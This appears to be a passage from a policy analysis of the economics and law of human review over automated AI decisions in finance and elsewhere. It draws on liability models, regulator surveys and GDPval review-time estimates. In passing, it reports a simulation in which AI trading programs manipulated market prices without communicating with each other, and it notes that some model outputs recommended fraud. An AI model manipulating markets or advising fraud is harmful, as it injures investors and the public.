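Htin would replace the vague burden with duties a court can check, such as designing the reviewer's screen around human limits and training staff on how the system fails. Developers who follow a recognised risk standard would have a defence, as they already do under a Texas law. If deployers had a similar defence, good testing and records could protect them legally, and they would have less reason to employ a reviewer for show.

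### Overconfident users and shared liability

The company may also review too little because it underestimates its software's error rate. If it thinks the rate is 0.4% when it is actually 2%, it will value the $60 review at $14 and skip it, even though it bears the whole cost of its mistakes. Oytana and Obidzinski examine whether sharing liability between an AI system's manufacturer and its user can correct this kind of overconfidence.

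In the model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the system and what to charge for it. A user, such as a doctor, buys a prediction about whether a patient has cancer, then decides how much effort to put into finding out whether treatment would help that patient. That effort can prevent a harmful treatment when the prediction is wrong.

If users judge the system's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them pay for all the harm it causes. They then take as much care as the harm justifies, and they will pay more for a more accurate system, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. Standard AI contracts come close to this rule because they leave most losses with the customer, so on this account they are efficient if customers know how often the software fails.

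Suppose instead that the predictions are wrong 5% of the time but the user believes the figure is 1%. The user perceives only a fifth of the benefit of checking, and so checks too little. If the law moves half of the liability to the manufacturer, the perceived benefit falls to a tenth of the actual benefit, which further weakens the user's incentive to check.

Sharing liability with the manufacturer can still lead overconfident users to take more care, because it changes how much the manufacturer spends on accuracy. Some of these users overrate each improvement in accuracy, so the manufacturer profits by spending more on accuracy than it is worth. Giving the manufacturer part of the liability reduces that spending, which makes the system less accurate and leads users to check more. If this outweighs the effect of the users' smaller share of the liability, they take more care overall. Other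 users underrate improvements, which leads the manufacturer to spend too little, and sharing liability could then either increase or reduce users' care. Oytana and Obidzinski find that no division of liability gives the ideal result when users are overconfident, except in a special case. Users who distrust the system instead check too much.

The model behind these results has a single manufacturer and assumes that both sides can afford to pay for the harm. It also treats the user as one person, whereas in a company the employee who trusts the software too much may work for managers who have measured its error rate. The case for shifting liability to the vendor is probably strongest for small companies that can't test what they buy, since a bank with its own validation team has less excuse for overconfidence.

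### The directors' own position

Directors approve a company's policy on human review, and their interests differ from the shareholders'. Suppose removing the reviewers would save a company $10 million a year but add a 1% annual chance of a scandal costing $300 million. Shareholders would gain $7 million a year on average, and most could tolerate the risk because they own shares in many companies.

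A director with no shares gains nothing from the change. If the scandal would cost that director $1 million in lost board seats and future fees, the expected personal loss is $10,000 a year. The director therefore has a reason to vote to keep the reviewers, even though keeping them costs the shareholders $7 million. If most of the board is in the same position, the company will supervise more than its owners want.

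Several arrangements weaken this effect. The usual Delaware charter clause removes liability for carelessness, and insurance pays for most of what remains. Directors who own shares also receive part of the gain from removing the reviewers. In the example, a director who owns 0.2% of the company would gain $14,000 a year on average, more than the $10,000 expected loss.

These replies are only partly convincing. Insurance doesn't restore a reputation, and a policy that excludes AI doesn't pay for the lawsuit. The director in the example would need about 0.14% of the shares to break even, which in a $10 billion company is a $14 million holding, probably more than most outside directors have. Chief executives often own more, and a bonus for cutting costs could tempt them to supervise too little. The net effect on a particular company therefore depends on who makes the decision, which can't be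 determined from the argument about incentives.

The type of supervision also depends on what directors fear. A reporting system that reaches the board is their best protection against a Caremark claim, and reviewing individual files adds little. If they are more worried about a hostile newspaper story or a parliamentary hearing, being able to say that a person looked at every case may help more.

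### Keeping staff in case the rules tighten

A company that dismisses its reviewers may have to hire them again if the law changes. Keeping some of them is therefore a kind of option, which costs money now and is valuable only if the rules tighten.

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) score a role's regulatory exposure from 0 to 1, as part of a method they developed at the AI lab of the bank Santander. The role's effect on customers counts for 40% of the score, local rules and past sanctions for 40%, and the cost of bringing human oversight back for 20%. At 0.70 or above, the software does the work and a person supervises it. The method assumes that exposure rises by 0.05 a year. A role that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years, so the bank could automate it now but would have to reconsider by then.

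The lab's own experts set the weights by consensus, and the yearly rise is also an assumption. Recent experience doesn't support that rise very well. The EU has delayed its AI Act, and Colorado has narrowed its law. Oytana and Obidzinski note that the EU also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. One of the Santander examples, a British loan-approval role that scores 0.85, treats human review as mandatory, although British lenders are now allowed to let software decide most applications alone.

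The option may also be worth less than it sounds. In the British example, bringing human oversight back would cost €200,000. If there were a 10% chance each year that the law would require it, avoiding that cost would be worth €20,000 a year, less than the salary of one surplus reviewer. That might justify keeping written procedures and a way to send files back to people, but not a whole team. The option would be worth much more if a regulator could ban the software at short notice, because the company would then lose business while it recruited.

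### When skipping review becomes the cheaper choice

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies to supervise too little. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is the wage of the expert who checks it, multiplied by the time an error takes to appear and divided by the expert's experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, but a bad loan can take years to show, and someone has to bear the risk in the meantime.

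The cost of checking automated work does not automatically fall as computers improve. It may rise, because companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would later become expert reviewers. That would also make the option to rehire more expensive than the Santander figures suggest. A company checks a task only if verification costs less than its "verification budget", the most it is willing to pay for safety. As automation gets cheaper, it spreads to more tasks whose results cost too much to check. Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational" because the company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

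The break-even test doesn't include the cost of running the software, so cheaper automation doesn't by itself make review less worthwhile. A $60 review that prevents $70 of loss is worth buying whether the software costs $10 per decision or one cent. Cheaper software does have indirect effects, because it leads firms to automate new tasks that are harder to check, and the extra demand for experts raises c. Review also becomes more conspicuous when it makes up nearly all of the cost of a decision, and a competitor that skips it can charge much less until it has to pay for its mistakes.

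Fagan expects oversight to erode because the software outperforms its reviewers, which makes p low. This is a more benign explanation than that of Catalini and colleagues, in which people stop checking although the errors still matter. A company with no reviewers could fit either explanation, and only its error rates and the harm from its mistakes would distinguish them.

Whether liability stops a company from harmfully skipping review depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. Suppose an uncaught error causes $20,000 of harm in total, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and having a reviewer gives the company no legal protection.

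| Cost of one review | Error rate | Harm prevented per review | Share of the harm the company must expect to pay before review is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 2% | $200 | 30% |
| $150 | 2% | $200 | 75% |
| $60 | 1% | $100 | 60% |
| $60 | 0.5% | $50 | More than 100% |

If one victim in five notices the error and recovers the full loss, the company expects to pay 20% of the harm and skips review in every row. In the first three rows the law fails, because review would prevent more harm than it costs. In the last row the company is right to skip review, which would cost more than the harm it prevents. Penalties large enough to force review there would make society worse off, unless it served some other purpose, such as treating applicants with respect.

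Liability is likely to be too weak where victims can't tell that software harmed them or where the harm appears years later. It is also too weak where the company couldn't pay the damages. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $20 million claim than a $1 million one. Catalini and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance or capital requirements for large deployments, along with standard incident reports so that insurers can price the risk. They concede that private insurers may not be able to cover the systemic effects of very advanced AI.

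They expect expert reviewers to remain where failure is expensive for the company, such as in healthcare, financial services and defence. Banks and insurers are therefore among the companies least likely to abandon review for the reasons in this model. A bank is more likely to stop reviewing decisions that customers rarely challenge, such as the order in which staff answer complaints.

A vendor or a review firm could also voluntarily accept more liability to prove that its reviewers are good. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that customers can't judge a reviewer's skill from the output, and that the skill decays when the software is usually right. A promise to pay for each missed error can reveal that skill. At an error rate of 2%, a firm that promises $10,000 per miss would pay an average of $20 per decision if its reviewers catch 90% of errors, and $100 if they catch half.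 The promise works only if courts enforce it, and English courts may refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. Bauer points out that this is circular, because the interest in preserving reviewers' skill exists only if large promises already separate good firms from bad ones.

Higher penalties can also backfire. In Likas's model of money laundering through trade, cited in *The Institutional Window* (2026), heavier penalties can lead firms to complicate their documents instead of obeying the law. A lender facing heavy damages could similarly keep its reviewers but ask them to write less down.

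## Whether legal pressure is what keeps people in place

A lender that has people review its automated loan refusals may be worried about the law, mistakes by its software, or both. It may also still employ underwriters simply because nobody has reorganised the department.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the law keeps reviewers in place, companies should cut review when lawmakers relax a rule, even if the software has not improved. If Fagan is right that oversight lasts only while people can compete with the software, reviewers should disappear as software improves, at a similar pace in countries with strict and lenient laws. If slow organisations are the cause, new companies should employ fewer reviewers than old ones under the same law.

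### Tests that could separate the explanations

A convincing test would compare similar companies or tasks under different legal rules, or the same companies before and after a rule changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes three statistical methods that use such comparisons. The paper is about how automation affects harm, but the methods could also measure how the law affects supervision.

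A difference-in-differences study needs a rule that changes in one place but not in another. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, while the EU kept Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose people reviewed 40% of loan refusals in Britain and 42% in Germany before the change, and 25% and 38% two years later. The German fall of 4 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much better software would have reduced human review in Britain without the rule change. The other 11 points of the British fall would be the effect of the rule change, as long as nothing else changed in only one of the countries. Even then, the study would measure the effect of only one rule, because British lenders would still face lawsuits, contract terms and the financial regulator.

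Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose a law requires a person to approve payments above $10,000. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 are about equally likely to be wrong, so a jump in review at $10,000 must come from the law. If people review every payment just above the line and 85% of those just below it, the company would do most of this review without the law. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Act could provide such a threshold, but this seems less promising because the act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by a score that could fall just below a cutoff.

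The third method, instrumental variables, first estimates how much an outside event changes the level of automation, then uses that estimate to study harm. One of the paper's examples is a rule requiring companies to automate certain decisions. If the rule required human review instead, the first step alone would measure the law's effect on automation.

American health insurance may offer the best opportunity for a test. At different times, states have introduced rules on who may deny coverage, and those rules don't apply to plans that large employers fund themselves. Many insurers administer both kinds of plan, so a researcher could compare denials by the same company under different rules, perhaps with the same software. But an insurer might use one procedure for all its plans to keep things simple. The law would then cause human review in the exempt plans too, and the comparison would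 miss that effect.

A bank that operates in several countries could make a similar comparison with its own records. The Santander method described earlier assumes that local law matters, because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues multiply a role's score for local rules by a country factor between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, a role might score 0.8 for its effect on customers, 0.8 for local rules before the adjustment and 0.5 for the cost of bringing people back. Its regulatory exposure would be 0.68 with the lowest factor and 0.80 with the highest, so it would exceed the 0.70 threshold for human supervision only in the stricter country. The number of people the bank actually kept in each country would be better evidence than the formula.

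A limited search of preprints found no study that applies any of these methods to human review of automated decisions, though one may exist elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of financial firms, which can show what firms do now but not what they would do under different laws.

### What British financial firms let software decide

In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and FCA, about 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24%, or about 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. As mentioned earlier, 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

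Many of the remaining uses would not have needed a reviewer under any law. Nearly half involved no automated decision-making, and the firms rated 62% of their uses as having low materiality, which roughly means little impact on the business.

The Bank of England and FCA published a follow-up on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, with the following degrees of authority.

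| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Both figures for full autonomy are 2%, but the 2024 one is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of firms, so they don't show whether full autonomy has changed. A firm that ran one of its fifty systems without people would have barely affected the 2024 figure. The regulators also caution that changes in the survey's respondents and scope limit comparisons between years.

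The follow-up gives some early evidence on the effect of the British rule change. The looser rules had applied for more than eight months when the survey came out, yet no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to approve customer outcomes within the following year. If the old rule had been the main obstacle, more firms would presumably have had such plans. The evidence is weak because large firms need more than a few months to redesign a lending process, and the Information Commissioner's Office still interprets human involvement strictly. Many lenders also automate credit decisions with conventional scoring models, which a question about agents doesn't cover.

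The same ceiling of 9% applied to executing trades, where the law on automated decisions about individuals matters much less. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. A bad trade directly costs the firm or its investors money, so a firm has good reason to be careful even if no regulator is watching. Older trading algorithms have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one, which suggests that these firms distrust the newer systems more than they fear automation in general.

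But trading also carries some legal risk. The same report describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI trading programs ended up manipulating prices without communicating with each other. A bank whose software did this could face a market abuse case, so the law may be part of why banks keep a trader in charge.

### What firms see as obstacles

The 2024 British survey also asked firms what constrained their use of AI. The table shows the top three regulatory constraints and the top three others.

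| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
| Safety, security and robustness of the models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

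More firms cited technical problems and a shortage of skills than cited any regulation. But the law was a serious obstacle for some. Data protection was a large constraint for 23% of firms, compared with 19% for safety and robustness.

The question was about adopting AI, so the answers are only indirect evidence about supervision. Data protection law also covers which data a firm may use and where it may store them. A lender that gives up on a new model because of those rules has no automated decisions to review. Another lender might find the rules easy to follow but still have an employee read every refusal.

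Firms that don't fully understand their AI systems also have an obvious reason to keep people watching them, though people who don't understand a system may not be much help. In 2024, 46% of British firms using or planning to use AI only partly understood the technology, largely because other companies had built the models. In the 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网, only 24% knew their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

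The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations that answered between October 2025 and January 2026, including 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 41% named talent as a main difficulty in adopting AI and 40% named data, while 23% named the regulatory and legal environment. Old computer systems were another common obstacle.

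The firms' answers about risk follow a similar pattern. About 70% named unreliable output as a leading technical risk. On a separate list of financial risks, 36% named legal, contractual and intellectual property problems, and 31% named regulation and compliance.

At face value, these answers suggest that firms worry more about bad software than about the law, but the survey can't separate the two worries because its categories overlap. In the previous section's example, claims and fines made up $3,000 of the $5,000 cost of an uncaught error, yet a manager at that company might well describe the problem as "unreliable output". The Cambridge Centre also warns that its data can't establish causes because they were collected at a single point in time.

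### Who worries about losing human oversight

In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators. If firms kept people mainly to satisfy regulators, regulators would probably name this risk more often than firms.

The survey combines this risk with "collective forgetting", which happens when an organisation automates a process and its staff lose the ability to run it by hand. A bank has commercial reasons to worry about that, because it may need those staff in a crisis. But it could keep them in practice with regular drills, without having them review every decision. Some respondents may also have been thinking about who would take the blame if nobody could step in.

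Banks also have reasons to keep people that have little to do with error rates or the law. The Santander method has a separate score for roles that customers trust because a person fills them. The score combines how closely customers deal with the employee, how visible the role is to the public and how its loss would affect other staff. A branch adviser scores about 0.90, and the recommendation is to use software to assist the adviser, not replace them.

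Firms and regulators also disagree about who should be responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 18% of financial firms placed primary accountability for harm from AI on the regulated firm, compared with 38% of regulators. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case. A bank that expects its vendor to share liability has less reason to hire reviewers. But firms may prefer to share responsibility while knowing that the regulator will hold them to account.

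Some firms may not know which rules apply to them. Of 333 firms surveyed, 216 said that both AI-specific and financial regulation applied to their use of AI, and 193 said that they were not currently subject to any requirements on it. Respondents could choose several answers, so at least 76 firms must have given both of these contradictory answers. Either those firms were confused about the law or the options were confusing. Either way, we would learn very little from comparing the "regulated" firms in this survey with the "unregulated" ones.

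In the Cambridge survey, 65% of the 263 firms that answered a question on bias did not monitor their AI models for it. The 2026 British survey found that 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. A company mainly afraid of discrimination claims would have good reason to measure how its software treats different groups, so fear of the law seems weaker than lawyers' briefings imply. Or firms may respond to legal risk with policies and reviewers, which are easy to show to a regulator, and put less effort into measurement. Regulators also put little pressure on firms to measure bias, since only 5% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey collected data on it.

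### Caution inside risk departments

The best evidence that the law matters comes from three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. The Bank of England (2026), summarizing them, reports that firms' risk departments, which check the work of the business teams, remain cautious about AI and may delay its introduction. Possible reasons are a shortage of people who understand the technology and the wish to show comprehensively that the firm meets its regulators' expectations. The participants disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary.

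The participants mostly supported the existing rules, however, and saw no need yet for detailed new ones on AI. They may have been polite, since the Bank of England hosted the discussions and observers from the FCA and the Treasury attended. But the specific problems they raised delay automation and don't explain why a firm would keep a reviewer once the system is running. Several participants found that the formal impact assessments data protection law requires in some situations slowed them down. Contract negotiations took longer because AI suppliers didn't always know what regulated firms must comply with. Different national rules also made it harder to use the same system across borders.

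The desire to prove compliance might be what keeps people in place. Some participants noted that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, no longer works well for complex systems. A risk manager who can't show how the software reaches its decisions can at least show a supervisor a signed-off file. Several participants wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. They thought that AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a person in the loop.

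Central banks, supervisors and financial firms described similar caution in workshops for Project Noor, which is developing tools to help supervisors examine AI models. According to an account in the Cambridge report, participants saw little willingness to use generative AI or agents where the stakes are high, and banks were generally cautious because some supervisors had not given detailed guidance. In the report's survey, 69% of firms wanted regulators to clarify their guidance on AI.

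This kind of pressure would be hard to detect by studying a change in the law. Suppose Parliament repeals a rule on human review, but risk managers still don't know what the FCA will accept as proof of good control. They would probably keep the reviewers, and researchers comparing staffing before and after the repeal would wrongly conclude that the law had never mattered. An FCA statement that a specific set of tests is sufficient might change staffing more than the repeal would.

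### Firms that already give software more autonomy

Other surveys seem to show much more autonomy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 62% of financial services organisations had deployed AI agents, and 93% of those had given the agents some autonomy. These figures imply that about 58% of the organisations surveyed had agents with some autonomy, while 2% of British firms had broadly autonomous ones.

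The results differ mostly because the surveys define autonomy differently. "Some level of autonomy" could describe an agent that resets a customer's password within fixed rules, and the British survey would put that agent in the second row of the earlier table, with 46% of firms. The respondents also differed, since the American-based alliance questioned 340 IT and security professionals around the world. Anjuna, which sells security software for AI systems, commissioned the alliance's survey (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and it benefits if banks think that autonomy is growing faster than control.

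Still, the British survey is evidence that the law does not stop financial firms from letting software act alone. Firms appear to allow it where mistakes do little damage. 16% of firms used agents for automated communications with customers, and 34% did so or planned to, compared with at most 9% for payments, trades and customer outcomes. Mistakes in the second group carry more legal risk and also do more damage apart from the legal risk, so either could explain the difference.

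The FCA also expects firms to delegate more to AI. Sheldon Mills, who led its June 2026 review of AI in finance, described the central challenge as balancing "enabling delegation and managing autonomy", according to CIO Dive. A regulator with that aim is unlikely to require human review of every decision, though it could still punish a firm that delegates badly.

Differences between old and new companies suggest that slow organisations are part of the explanation. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of fintechs (newer, technology-based finance companies) were adopting AI agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Traditional institutions were also more likely to struggle with data (49% compared with 34%) and to run their systems on their own premises or a local cloud. A bank and a fintech that lend in the same country must follow much the same data protection law, so that law can't easily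 explain the gap.

Oversight by financial regulators might explain some of the difference between large banks and start-ups, because large banks usually face closer scrutiny and the survey doesn't match firms by country or type of business. Firms can also adopt agents without removing reviewers. A fintech could introduce agents years before its competitors and still have an employee approve every payment.

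## How much of the gain review time uses up

A company that keeps human reviewers loses part of the time its software saves, whatever its reasons for keeping them. How much it loses depends on how long a review takes compared with doing the work by hand, and on how often the reviewer has to discard the software's work and start again.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known estimates of both the gain and the review time. It tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, customer service and financial analysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own versions of the work. Other professionals then compared these with the models' versions without knowing which was which.

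Most tasks in *GDPval* produce a document rather than a decision about a person. One example, from its 2026 conference poster, is a procedure for staff who handle reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. A lender therefore can't use the results to estimate how long it takes to review a loan refusal. But they do show what happens to a very large saving once someone has to check the output.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

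The paper's speed estimates use 220 of the tasks and four quantities:

- H is the time an expert takes to do the task by hand, 404 minutes on average.
- R is the time an expert takes to review the model's output, 109 minutes on average.
- M is the time the model takes, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- w is the share of the model's outputs that are good enough, 39% for GPT-5.

Suppose an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

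M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5 the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert would have needed 404 minutes without the model, so using it is 1.12 times as fast. If nobody reviewed anything, the task would take 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast.

The expert could also keep asking until an output passes. Each attempt takes M + R, and at a 39% success rate the expert needs about 2.6 attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand.

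With a weak model, review can take more time than the model saves. GPT-4o's output passed only 12.5% of the time. Trying it once slowed the expert to 0.87 times the unaided speed, and trying it repeatedly took more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. With these review times, a model has to succeed at least 28% of the time before it saves any time.

The savings in money are slightly larger. An expert's work on a task costs $361 at median wages, a review costs $86, and GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. Working by hand costs 1.18 times as much as one attempt with review, and 1.63 times as much as repeated attempts.

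### What the estimates leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their method underrates the models in one respect. After a bad first result, an expert would improve the instructions and review the next attempt faster, but the formula uses the same chance of success and the same review time for every attempt.

Other simplifications favour the models. The estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields. The tasks also came with precise instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut those instructions to 42% of their original length, partly because it had trouble working out the context. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, though other professionals in the same occupation checked them.

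The 109 minutes may not be a good guide to how long review takes at work. Software recorded how long graders took the first time they assessed a task, which involved ranking two or more pieces of work. A loan officer usually reads one file, which should be quicker. But the graders weren't responsible for the consequences of their rankings, and an employee who could be blamed for a wrongful refusal might well take longer.

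The method also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing an expert's work, although Patwardhan and colleagues say that such review is common for these tasks. If a supervisor would spend 109 minutes reviewing the work whether an expert or software produced it, automation adds no review time. For example, if a bank's senior underwriters already countersign every refusal by a junior colleague, they spend no extra time countersigning the software's refusals instead.

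### What better models change

GPT-5 is far behind the current models. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9% of tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. (The paper defines w as the share of outputs rated better than the expert's, but its figure for GPT-5 is almost identical to the 38.8% above, so w probably includes ties too.) OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

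Newer results use a different scale, the Elo rating system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, while experts' work is rated about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866.

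These ratings probably overstate w compared with the original test. Converting them gives GPT-5.5 a w of about 94%, well above the 84.9% that OpenAI reported for it. By the same conversion, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 748 points would mean that it beats the experts about 99% of the time. A value of 0.85 is a cautious estimate for a strong model in late 2026, and 1 is the upper limit.

The table applies the one-attempt formula to four success rates. The first two rows use results from the paper. The last two are illustrations that assume review still takes 109 minutes and the model is as fast as GPT-5.

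| Success rate (w) | Review | Expected time redoing the task | Total, including the model's time | Speed compared with an expert | Expert's time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 109 min | 354 min | 464 min | 0.87 times | −15% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 109 min | 246 min | 360 min | 1.12 times | 11% |
| 85% | 109 min | 61 min | 174 min | 2.3 times | 57% |
| 100% | 109 min | 0 | 114 min | 3.6 times | 72% |

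Even a perfect model would be only 3.6 times as fast as an expert, because someone would have to spend 109 minutes checking its work. If the model answered instantly, it would still be only 3.7 times as fast.

Published speed comparisons often omit review. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it said the model worked more than 11 times as fast as experts and at less than 1% of the cost, according to the news aggregator Briefly. At 11 times the speed, a task would take the model about 37 minutes. Adding 109 minutes of review and a 29% chance of redoing the work brings the total to 263 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast as an expert. An employee can do other work while the model runs, though, so the saving in paid hours would be somewhat larger.

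Improvements in scores are also only weakly related to growth in use at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares the improvement in GDPval scores with the growth in business use across 19 kinds of department. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34, which means that score improvements account for only about 12% of the variation in growth.

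### Why ratios mislead

Full review uses up about a quarter of the time that a perfect model would save. Without review, the model saves 99% of the expert's time, and with full review it saves 72%. The loss looks much larger when measured as speed, which falls from 90 times as fast as the expert to 3.6 times as fast.

The ratio exaggerates the effect of review because it divides by the time that remains. If a task takes 4.5 minutes, adding 10 minutes of checking cuts the ratio from 90 to 28, although those 10 minutes are only 2.5% of the time the expert used to spend. A board deciding how many people to employ should look at hours rather than the ratio.

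The effect of the law is smaller still, because most companies would check some of the output anyway. Suppose the model is perfect but the company isn't certain of that, so it would choose to review one task in five. It would save an average of 378 minutes per task. If a statute or contract makes it review every task, it saves 290 minutes. The requirement therefore uses up 87 minutes per task, or about 23% of the time the company would otherwise have saved. That is 22% of the gross gain, the measure used for the lender's offset at the start. The speed ratio falls by 76%, from 15 to 3.6, which makes the loss look more than three times as large as it is.

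When the software itself takes little time to run, the offset due to law is roughly the share of cases that people review only because of the law, multiplied by the time a review takes as a share of the time the task takes by hand. The lender in the earlier example reviews 18% of cases only because of the law, and a review takes a third as long as deciding an application by hand, so the offset is 18% × 1/3, or 6%, as before.

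The next table uses this rule to estimate the offset when the law requires a person to review every case. All the figures in it are illustrative.

| Review time as a share of the time the task takes by hand | Company would review nothing | Company would review one case in five | Company would review four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 27% (the GDPval tasks) | 27% | 22% | 5% |
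| 33% (the lender) | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The thorough review that people can request under Colorado's new law could take as long as the bottom row assumes. If a law required that review for every decision, the only reason left to automate might be consistency. At the other extreme, an employee who clicks "confirm" every four seconds uses up almost none of the gain.

So the productivity lost to a law depends at least as much on its standard for a proper review as on the number of cases it covers. The rule also explains why the loss varies so much between companies. A cautious bank that already reviews four cases in five loses little when a statute makes review compulsory, while a start-up that had planned to review nothing loses a lot.

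### Correcting bad work and reviewing good work

Most of the time lost with GPT-5 was unrelated to the law. The gross gain was about 400 minutes per task, but the net gain after one attempt was only 44. Experts spent 246 of the 356 lost minutes redoing work that wasn't good enough. Any company that wanted good work would have spent that time even without legal liability.

Review accounts for a larger share of the lost time as models improve: 31% with GPT-5, 64% with a model that succeeds 85% of the time, and all of it with a perfect model. A legal requirement to review everything therefore matters more once the software is good enough that a company would prefer to stop checking everything. While the software is poor, the requirement changes little, because a sensible company would check nearly everything anyway.

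The two kinds of added time are hard to separate even in a hypothetical example. Suppose again that the company would choose to review one task in five, but the model now succeeds 85% of the time. Compulsory review of every task adds an average of 136 minutes per task. Reviewers spend 87 of those minutes reading and 49 redoing substandard work that the company would otherwise have sent out. It would be unfair to count all 136 minutes as a burden of the law, because the 49 minutes improved the work, though a company willing to send out mediocre work might still count them.

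The time saved also depends on what counts as a failure. GPT-5's output counted as a failure whenever graders preferred the expert's version. Other experts reviewed a sample of these failures and most often judged the output acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the failures as bad or catastrophic, which is 18% of all outputs. A company that needs usable work, not work that matches an expert with 14 years' experience, would therefore redo 18% of the tasks instead of 61%. With the same model and reviewers, one attempt with review would then be about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand.

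About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, which works out to roughly one in 55 of all its outputs. Under the break-even test described earlier, if a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, an $86 review pays for itself once a catastrophic mistake costs the company about $9,400. Many mistakes in medicine or lending would cost more than that, so many companies would review GPT-5's work on such tasks even if no law required it. If a model made a tenth as many catastrophic mistakes, each one would have to cost $94,000 for the same review to be worthwhile.

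### Time spent checking at work

Few studies of real workplaces record how long people spend checking AI output. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did so in a 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

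For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, this is about 11 minutes of checking out of a total of 119. Even if checking had taken no time, the programmers would still have been slower with AI, so review explains only part of the slowdown. The models date from early 2025 and are long out of date. But the 9% is still useful as an example of voluntary checking, since the programmers were working on open-source projects and no regulator required them to read the code.

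Faros AI, which sells software for managing engineering teams, published company data on more than 10,000 developers in the same year. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, and their review times rose by 91%. Much of that increase was probably waiting time, as changes queued for the same few senior engineers. If reviewers had instead spent 91% longer on each of twice as many changes, their workload would have nearly quadrupled. Delays also hurt a company, but they don't add to the hours of review it pays for.

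Companies often leave out the time spent checking when they describe their own savings. OpenAI reports that its finance team used AI to go through 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Its announcement doesn't give the time staff spent verifying the results, so the two weeks may already be a net figure. Another team at the company built an agent that handles low-risk requests for speakers by itself and passes riskier ones to a person, though there is no sign that a law required this review.

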